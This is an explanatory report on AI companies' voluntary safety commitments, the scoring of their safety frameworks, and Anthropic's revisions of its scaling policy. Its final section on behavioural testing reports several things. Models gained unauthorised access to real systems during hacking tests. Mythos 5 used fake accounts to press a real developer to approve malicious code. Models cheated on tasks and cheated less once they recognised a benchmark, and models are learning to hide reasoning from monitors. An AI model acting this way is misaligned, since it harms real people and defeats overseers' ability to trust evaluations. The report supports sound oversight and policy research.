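Sixteen companies signed the next set of promises at a summit in South Korea in May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported. This time, each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies could set the thresholds themselves, and again faced no penalty for breaking their promises.

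By the time of the Paris summit, political interest had shifted elsewhere. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes presentations on company safety frameworks being held offsite, in hotels around the city. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog that rates the frameworks on a public tracker, concluded that companies had fallen short of the promises they made in Seoul. According to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, it also credited some companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with policies that specifically addressed biological weapons, cybersecurity and deceptive models.

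Most signatories eventually published a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) lists twelve that had and six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI then examined what the twelve frameworks commit companies to. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). Anthropic had the highest overall score with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

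These scores are very low partly because the standard is so demanding. The researchers call it aspirational, and some of the methods it would require for AI may not exist yet. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could promise much more using only provisions that others have already adopted.

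The frameworks are strongest on how a company makes its own decisions. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. The frameworks are much weaker where an outsider might constrain that decision, and all twelve scored zero on a commitment to let external evaluators write their reports without interference. Most used discretionary language about pausing, and executives typically had final authority. OpenAI was a partial exception, since its framework lets the board reverse a management decision.

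Companies readily promise to publish documents and follow procedures, and often keep those promises, but they are far more reluctant to give someone else the power to stop them. This pattern fits the record better than business interest alone.

Companies have reasons for keeping this discretion, since the science is young and a rule that looks sensible today may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Cohere, for example, left out risks from autonomous AI because it considered the research on them too immature. Stelling and colleagues accept that flexibility may suit a framework that a company uses to learn how to manage risk. But they object that such a framework gives outsiders little to hold the company to, which matters more now that laws have begun to rely on these documents.

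### Promises that changed

A company may be able to avoid breaking a voluntary safety promise by rewriting it. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, which let the researchers compare the versions line by line.

xAI's February 2025 version committed the company to having external red teams test its safeguards. In the August version, xAI said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted copies of its publications. A promise to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies also became something the company "may" do. Between the two versions, in July, xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to share evaluation results. The February draft had contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The August version had no such thresholds.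 A draft is not a final promise, so dropping the thresholds is weaker evidence of bad faith than the missing model card.

Google DeepMind's revision was less dramatic. The earlier version named three internal councils responsible for the framework, while the new one referred to an "appropriate governance function". DeepMind had said it would update its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is acceptably safe, through further testing, but now said it might do so if it deemed this necessary. Under the new version, it can also consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. If several companies do this, each one that lowers its standards gives the others a reason to lower theirs.

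Neither revision came with a clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues. They note that a company may simplify a public document while strengthening its internal work, or may have learned that an earlier commitment was poorly designed. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell why the company made the change. In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic published extensive reasoning when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally.

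The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do, although the promise made in Seoul contained no exception for companies whose rivals carry on.

The timing fits the inequality for binding promises, since companies gave up little by pledging to pause in 2023 and 2024, when no model was close to triggering a pause. But the companies also have an argument unrelated to profit, which is that the world may be no safer if one careful developer stops and the others don't.

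### Why the graders disagree

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for action on catastrophic AI risk, tries to grade companies' conduct as well as their documents. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, including test results, safety incidents, whistleblowing and military work. It used public material up to June 3 and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very advanced AI.

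The three studies agree on some things and differ noticeably on others:

| Company | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety practice (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
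| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead every column, but how Google DeepMind compares with Meta depends on the rating. DeepMind is well ahead in the index, and another tracker, AI Lab Watch, gave it 20% and Meta 5%. On frameworks, DeepMind is one point behind Meta, because Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks' wording, and Meta described its threat scenarios and monitoring in more detail.

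Some of the disagreement comes from the graders' views. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the index's panel includes several prominent researchers and advocates with significant concerns about advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which reflects opinion more than safety practice. The institute also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the seven differed. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, but they have a conflict of interest because SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company they ranked third.

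Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt. It argued that businesses using its models can add the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can scrutinise the models themselves. This is a fair complaint about some of the indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the framework it promised in Seoul.

A larger difficulty is that companies' written commitments can be better than their conduct. xAI shares the top score from Stelling and colleagues for committing to disclose its risk assessments, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. The Future of Life Institute considered the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Wang and colleagues credited companies for any constructive step, even when they also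 did something that worked against it. For example, Meta got its point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

OpenAI's 83% therefore means that it had published acceptable evidence for 25 of the 30 indicators, not that it kept five promises out of six. Scores may be too low for secretive companies and too high for companies with skilled policy writers, and only someone with access to internal records could correct them.

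### The promises of autumn 2026

On September 29, 2026, after a run of safety failures at AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The one-page text describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, though it leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

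The accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because audits and board oversight could give someone other than the chief executive a say. But its text is short and leaves a lot open. If Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI's pilot for outside evaluators plausibly satisfies the accord despite falling short of Altman's pledge, the accord does not constrain the company much.

The Paris Call followed on November 9, at a meeting hosted by President Macron of France. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies. Google and Meta, which had signed the accord in Washington, did not sign in Paris.

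Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company can do without changing its practices. Their promise to build mechanisms for shutting models down is firmer and extends to training and internal use, but outsiders would struggle to check it because only the company can see whether such a mechanism exists and works. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks force, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk.

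Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been kept, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months. The Paris Call sets no such deadline, but its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for shared material. These will be the easiest of its promises to check, because anyone can look for the repository and see what each company has put in it.

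## Should a safety commitment be rigid or open to revision?

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment in February 2026 is unusually well documented. The company published its reasons, the employee who led the rewrite of its safety policy defended it at length, and critics answered him in public. Other companies had copied the earlier policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven that adopted similar frameworks after Anthropic published the first one in September 2023.

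### What the early versions promised

Anthropic built its Responsible Scaling Policy from if-then rules. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), before it could go further. A model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon required ASL-3. Those safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and keep non-state attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic intended ASL-4 to keep out states as well, but never defined it in detail.

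In the 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), if the safeguards weren't ready, the company would first look for interim measures that protected equally well. If it found none, it would withdraw the model or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable.

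One of Anthropic's two ways out of this promise was an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened the clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world. In return, it would acknowledge the danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

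Anthropic could also get out of a commitment by rewriting the policy, which required its board's approval in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. Anthropic made three revisions before 2026. In October 2024, it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 did not have to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to trick a public model into helping them than to obtain stolen weights.

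### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But it moved protection against theft by states to a list of industry-wide recommendations, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

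The company also agreed to publish two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security, safeguards and other areas, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. In Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The reports also cover models that only staff use, if those models add significantly to the risk.

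Some safety commitments now depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to delay development and deployment in two situations. If Anthropic is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

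Neither of Anthropic's promises applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Both also require good evidence about what other companies are doing, and companies reveal little about their unreleased models. Better ways to verify rivals' safety claims would therefore make the promises apply more often. When neither applies, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

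Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old promises were also conditional in principle, because of the escape clause. But Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if other developers were careless. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others are careful or if it has a clear lead.

### The case for loosening the policy

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a rigid rule helps only if its author has predicted the future well. If not, he writes, the rule can force a company to spend effort on the wrong thing, and this work often falls to people who would otherwise be reducing risk in better ways. Staff who think a requirement is unreasonable may also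 follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

Karnofsky's second argument is that the old policy made it harder to assess risks honestly. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to pause or slow down, possibly for years, because he saw no quick way to protect model weights from states. He writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he didn't want its risk assessments to depend on resisting that pressure.

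The company itself decided whether it had crossed the line, so the more severe the consequence, the more it gained by deciding that it hadn't. The inequality for binding promises helps to explain this temptation. Anthropic dealt with it by removing the consequence. It could instead have let an outsider judge whether it had crossed the line, although Karnofsky sees practical obstacles to relying on outsiders, including a shortage of qualified reviewers without ties to the company.

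Third, Karnofsky doubts that a lone pause would make anyone safer. He expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic applied ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping weapon makers was low. More than nine months later, after running a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped and raised the alarm in such conditions would look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals would probably find it easier to recruit and raise money. Anthropic (2026) gave similar reasons in its announcement, adding that the political climate had turned against regulation.

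The commenter aysja replied to Karnofsky's post that if nobody can measure the risk well, no company can know that it is acting safely. To aysja, this seemed to call for more caution, but Anthropic had responded by removing its red lines. Karnofsky answered that stricter commitments aren't necessarily less reckless, because a pause is only one way to reduce risk and may not be the best one.

### Did the old policy change what Anthropic did?

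Karnofsky's best example of the old policy working is resistance to jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to do what its developer has trained it to refuse. ASL-3 required strong resistance to jailbreaks on requests related to certain weapons. Anthropic's researchers built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and Karnofsky says they prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

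Teams other than those that built the classifiers had to fit them into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap to run, handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get partner companies that offered the models to run the classifiers too. Many people on these teams had other priorities. Karnofsky believes that without a publicly declared goal, only some of them would have done their part, and the protection would have been weak.

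People disagree about how much protection this provided. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, where Karnofsky posted his essay, estimated that anyone could get past the safeguards with about ten hours of effort. Others replied that his example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's classifiers were not meant to cover at the time. A researcher involved in that case added that a later method, which did work for biology, took closer to 40 person-hours, and that Anthropic fixed the flaw after hearing about it. So the safeguards made an attack harder, though perhaps not hard enough to deter a well-organised group.

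The results on security were more mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes it harder to copy large files such as model weights. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet but worries that the company neglected duller, broader improvements. Employees also disagreed about what ASL-3 security required. Some thought it had to stop technical staff with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others assumed a much lower standard.

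All of this comes from Karnofsky, an insider who wanted to replace the policy and who, according to a commenter, has a financial stake in Anthropic through his marriage. Nobody can observe what the company would have done without the policy. But he had little reason to exaggerate what the rules had achieved when he was arguing against them, so his account of the classifiers is fairly credible.

Karnofsky and his critics disagree about why the policy worked. Karnofsky thinks it worked mostly because everyone in the company knew that leadership had publicly declared a goal, and he expects the Roadmap to have the same effect. Mowshowitz expects weaker incentives now that missing a goal no longer means stopping. One early result favours Karnofsky. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company met a goal for automated jailbreak-hunting almost three months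 ahead of schedule. But Anthropic set the goal itself and judged its own success.

### What the critics say Anthropic broke

Habryka reports that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to his mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't secure the model weights against states. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it.

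Hubinger now says he was describing what the text required, not promising that it would stay the same. Habryka compared this to a website that tells a worried user its privacy policy forbids sharing private messages, then changes the policy a week later and shares them. The user would feel deceived, even if the small print had always allowed changes.

People made decisions based on the policy. In a remark quoted by Mowshowitz, Ruben Bloom recalls that in 2022 employees reassured people that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI. After the company abandoned that position, he says, the policy became the case for its safety. Habryka describes people who argued that the United States had to build powerful AI before China, and who dismissed the risk that China would steal it because Anthropic had promised security against state attackers. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports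 the new version of the policy, concedes that he and others presented the early commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this deserved criticism.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom and who relied on it, though he didn't deny that it had happened. He also rejected the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes, since he began pushing for this change in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through. The delay is evidence of internal friction, but that friction gives outsiders little protection because they had no part in the process and couldn't have stopped the change.

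The critics mostly don't think Anthropic should have kept the old policy. Habryka calls it "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz thanks the company for admitting the change openly, before the old rules forced a decision. They question the value of its next promise. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic should now say it is "intending" to do things, because a promise that a company can withdraw on its own is only a statement of its plans.

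Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but later came to see it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and eventually used the escape clause, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because using the escape clause would have given the company a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. They worry most that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability.

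Karnofsky makes a good case against fixing detailed technical requirements years in advance, but that doesn't mean the company should control the revisions. Anthropic could have kept its safety requirements flexible while promising, say, 60 days' notice of any change, or giving an outside body a veto over weaker terms.

### How the current clauses hold up

The main clauses of version 3.4 differ in how much they leave to Anthropic's judgement:

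| Clause | Who decides whether it applies | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Reports | It always applies | Publish one every three to six months |
| Safety practices described in a Risk Report | It always applies | Keep to them, or track and report noteworthy deviations |
| Roadmap goals | They always apply, but Anthropic can change them | Report whether it met them |
| Delay when in the lead | Anthropic | Wait until it can argue that it has contained the risk, or loses its lead |
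| Delay to match careful competitors | Anthropic | Wait until its safeguards are as good as theirs |
| Mandatory external review | Anthropic's leadership, board or trust | Show a reviewer the report with minimal redactions and ask for public comments within 30 days |

The first clause is the easiest to enforce through public criticism because anyone can see whether a report has appeared, but it doesn't ensure that the report is good. Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check explicitly excludes substantive outcomes, which makes it close to the kind of audit that Power called a ritual.

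External review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI is dramatically accelerating AI progress. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for the rate of progress to roughly double. If progress is normally ninefold a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools.

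A report is significantly redacted if an outside safety researcher couldn't judge from the public version whether its conclusions were right. The chief executive, the board, the trust or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can each make that finding. At least 200 employees see the full report and can object. The condition also usefully lets Anthropic avoid a mandatory review by publishing more.

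In February, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required external review, though it was already running pilots. In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its policy. That alone doesn't show that a model had crossed the threshold for requiring external review.

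Karnofsky admits that the threshold for mandatory review should ideally be lower. He defends the higher threshold on the grounds that reviewers would see highly sensitive information and Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable verdict. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, partly because Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the non-profits best suited to the job. The clause is stronger than it was in version 3.0, because since April the trust has been able to request a review at any time. But even a damning review wouldn't stop a release, as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and don't have to wait for the reviewer to finish. They need approval from the board and the trust only when Anthropic's justification for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other developers already pose.

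The text of the policy is also easy to change. Anthropic issued four further versions between April and July 2026. Some changes tightened the rules, such as a duty to disclose that a redaction exists, while others loosened them. Anthropic had promised to show the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but replaced this with a promise to show it to at least 200 staff. In version 2.2, it had promised to publish revisions before they took effect. It may now publish them on the same day, so outsiders might have no time to object.

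### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, also has an escape clause. If OpenAI confirms that another developer has released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This last condition sets a minimum, which Anthropic's old footnote lacked, but that minimum is low if the other developer has almost no safeguards.

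Google DeepMind can now take competitors' models into account when it decides on a release, and it doesn't have to match or exceed anyone's safeguards to do so. None of the three companies needs an outsider's consent to rewrite its framework.

### A pause without a promise

On November 30, 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a limited pause. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also delayed training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the industry to slow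 down. He presents Anthropic's steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time.

Anthropic's pause gives some support to Karnofsky's view that a company without a rigid rule can still hold back. Mowshowitz wrote in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. The pause is too recent to meet that test, and stopping general release doesn't by itself prevent staff from using new models internally. Because Anthropic adopted the pause voluntarily, it can end it without breaking a promise. The company's October Roadmap does include the related goal of producing a policy framework by mid-January on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

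## Can testing a model's behaviour show that it is safe?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release decisions to risk thresholds and use tests to help judge whether a model has crossed one, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the policy think tank IAPS. Most of these tests are behavioural evaluations, which assess a model only by its outputs.

Tests can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails a test may still have the ability. Good conduct is similarly hard to establish, since a model that behaves well in 3,000 tests may behave badly in the next one.

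### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a model fails in a share p of all cases, where a failure might be answering a request it should refuse. If the tests are independent, the chance that n of them in a row show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

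If a model passes all n tests, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, n tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on a model's failure rate is 0.1%. That may be good enough for a tool that a small firm uses a few hundred times, but over a billion requests that rate would mean a million failures. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero, but these tests can't establish that. To lower the bound to one failure per billion requests, evaluators would need three billion tests without a failure.

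Even this modest result assumes, among other things, that the tests are independent. If evaluators write 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 originals, and the model treats every rewording alike, they have in effect run only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10%.

The tests also have to resemble real use, because the measured failure rate depends on which cases are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after a misconfiguration connected some cybersecurity tests to the open internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts the first scan had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many types and found no others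 as severe, which works out at one in 120 million. Neither figure is the rate a customer should expect, because the 141,000 transcripts came from hacking exercises and most of the 481 million gave Claude no comparable opportunity.

Long tasks make it harder to find a representative sample. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after safety incidents and concluded that tests should match both the length and the content of the work a model does in practice.

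Attackers don't choose prompts at random, so the assumption of random sampling doesn't hold for them. If one prompt in ten million gets past a model's safeguards, a random set of 3,000 prompts would miss every such prompt 99.97% of the time, but an attacker only has to find one and can then reuse and share it. In December 2025, the UK government reported that UK AISI had found some way around the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its testers needed to find a general-purpose jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The hours of skilled effort an attack takes are therefore a more useful measure of safeguards against deliberate misuse than a failure rate.

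The bound also changes if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the tests and behaves perfectly in all of those. Only the other (1 − r)n tests provide any information about its conduct when it believes a situation is real, so the bound becomes

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

If the model recognises 90% of 3,000 clean tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 10%, and if it recognises all of them, there is no bound.

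### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, is now common. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the institute's tests of recent models before release. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs of one such test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

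A model that suspects it is being tested can still behave as it would anywhere else. In its system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tries to measure whether the suspicion affects what the model does. An AI investigator examines transcripts of safety tests using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, and a second model scores them. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. The post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures. It credits Anthropic for measuring awareness but criticises it for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, readers don't know how to adjust the safety results.

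Some outside evidence suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line cut the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But on a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 had also cheated about a third as often as the next best model, and it still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed scoring system. Its good scores on the traps may partly reflect skill at spotting them.

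OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six made the right decision more often in real use than in comparable tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the test moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect objective moved them substantially in the other. So a model's guess about what evaluators want may matter more than whether it knows it is being tested, and a test can make a model look worse than it is.

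Bad behaviour in a test is still good evidence of a problem. In summer 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss misconduct merely because the model thought nothing was real.

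Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because it can result from either better training or a model's awareness that it is being tested. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which of the two explains the improvement.

Evaluators have relied on models' written reasoning to detect when models are aware of being tested, but that evidence is getting weaker. UK AISI found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among models it had tested was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though UK AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

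One response is to look inside the model. An Anthropic system card quoted by Ivanov reports that suppressing one internal signal of test awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Another is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes "deployment simulation", in which a new model continues real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. This makes the test harder to recognise and the sample more representative. Outside evaluators generally can't get such conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried using public chat data instead in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026).

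### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu treat evaluation awareness as one sign of a wider mismatch, which they call the audit gap. Governments increasingly want evidence about properties such as hidden objectives, while independent checkers mostly see outputs. Seth and Sankarapu define the gap using a five-step scale, which adds company documents and checks by the state to black-box, grey-box and white-box access. An instrument has a gap if the evidence it accepts requires more access than independent checkers can routinely get.

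They assign different evidence to different claims:

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is evidence from the model's internals needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Bias or robustness stays within set limits | Yes | No |
| The model has a certain ability | Yes | No |
| The model has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| The model does not deceive | No | Yes |

The table omits developers' common claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Elsewhere, Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence for narrow limits on capability but reject it for limits on catastrophic capabilities. The distinction is sensible because one well-defined task is easier to test than every route to a catastrophe, but they don't say which limits count as narrow.

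They then assessed whether an outsider could check the claims involved in 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. They rated 16 as partly checkable and three as requiring more access than checkers now have: the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and the vetoed bill that preceded it. Singapore's AI Verify scheme got the highest rating, because it mostly covers claims that tests can support. A United Nations resolution received no rating.

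The coding is the weakest part of the paper. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that it involves judgement about what checkers ought to be able to obtain, and they compared only four of the 21 entries with the original legal texts. They also depart from their own definition. They give SB 53 and the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models the same access code, tests plus documents, but rate only SB 53 as out of reach. They base that rating on what they think the law implicitly requires developers to know, rather than on the evidence it accepts. They also say that SB 53 dropped civil penalties, although California can seek fines under it.

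Seth and Sankarapu's main argument is that test results can look the same whether or not a model is hiding an objective. These problems don't undermine that argument, because it doesn't depend on the coding. But some of the laws may not require proof that a model has no hidden objective. Regulators in many fields require a sound process, such as documented risk management and incident reports, because they can't verify the outcome. Seth and Sankarapu concede that the gap may be partly deliberate.

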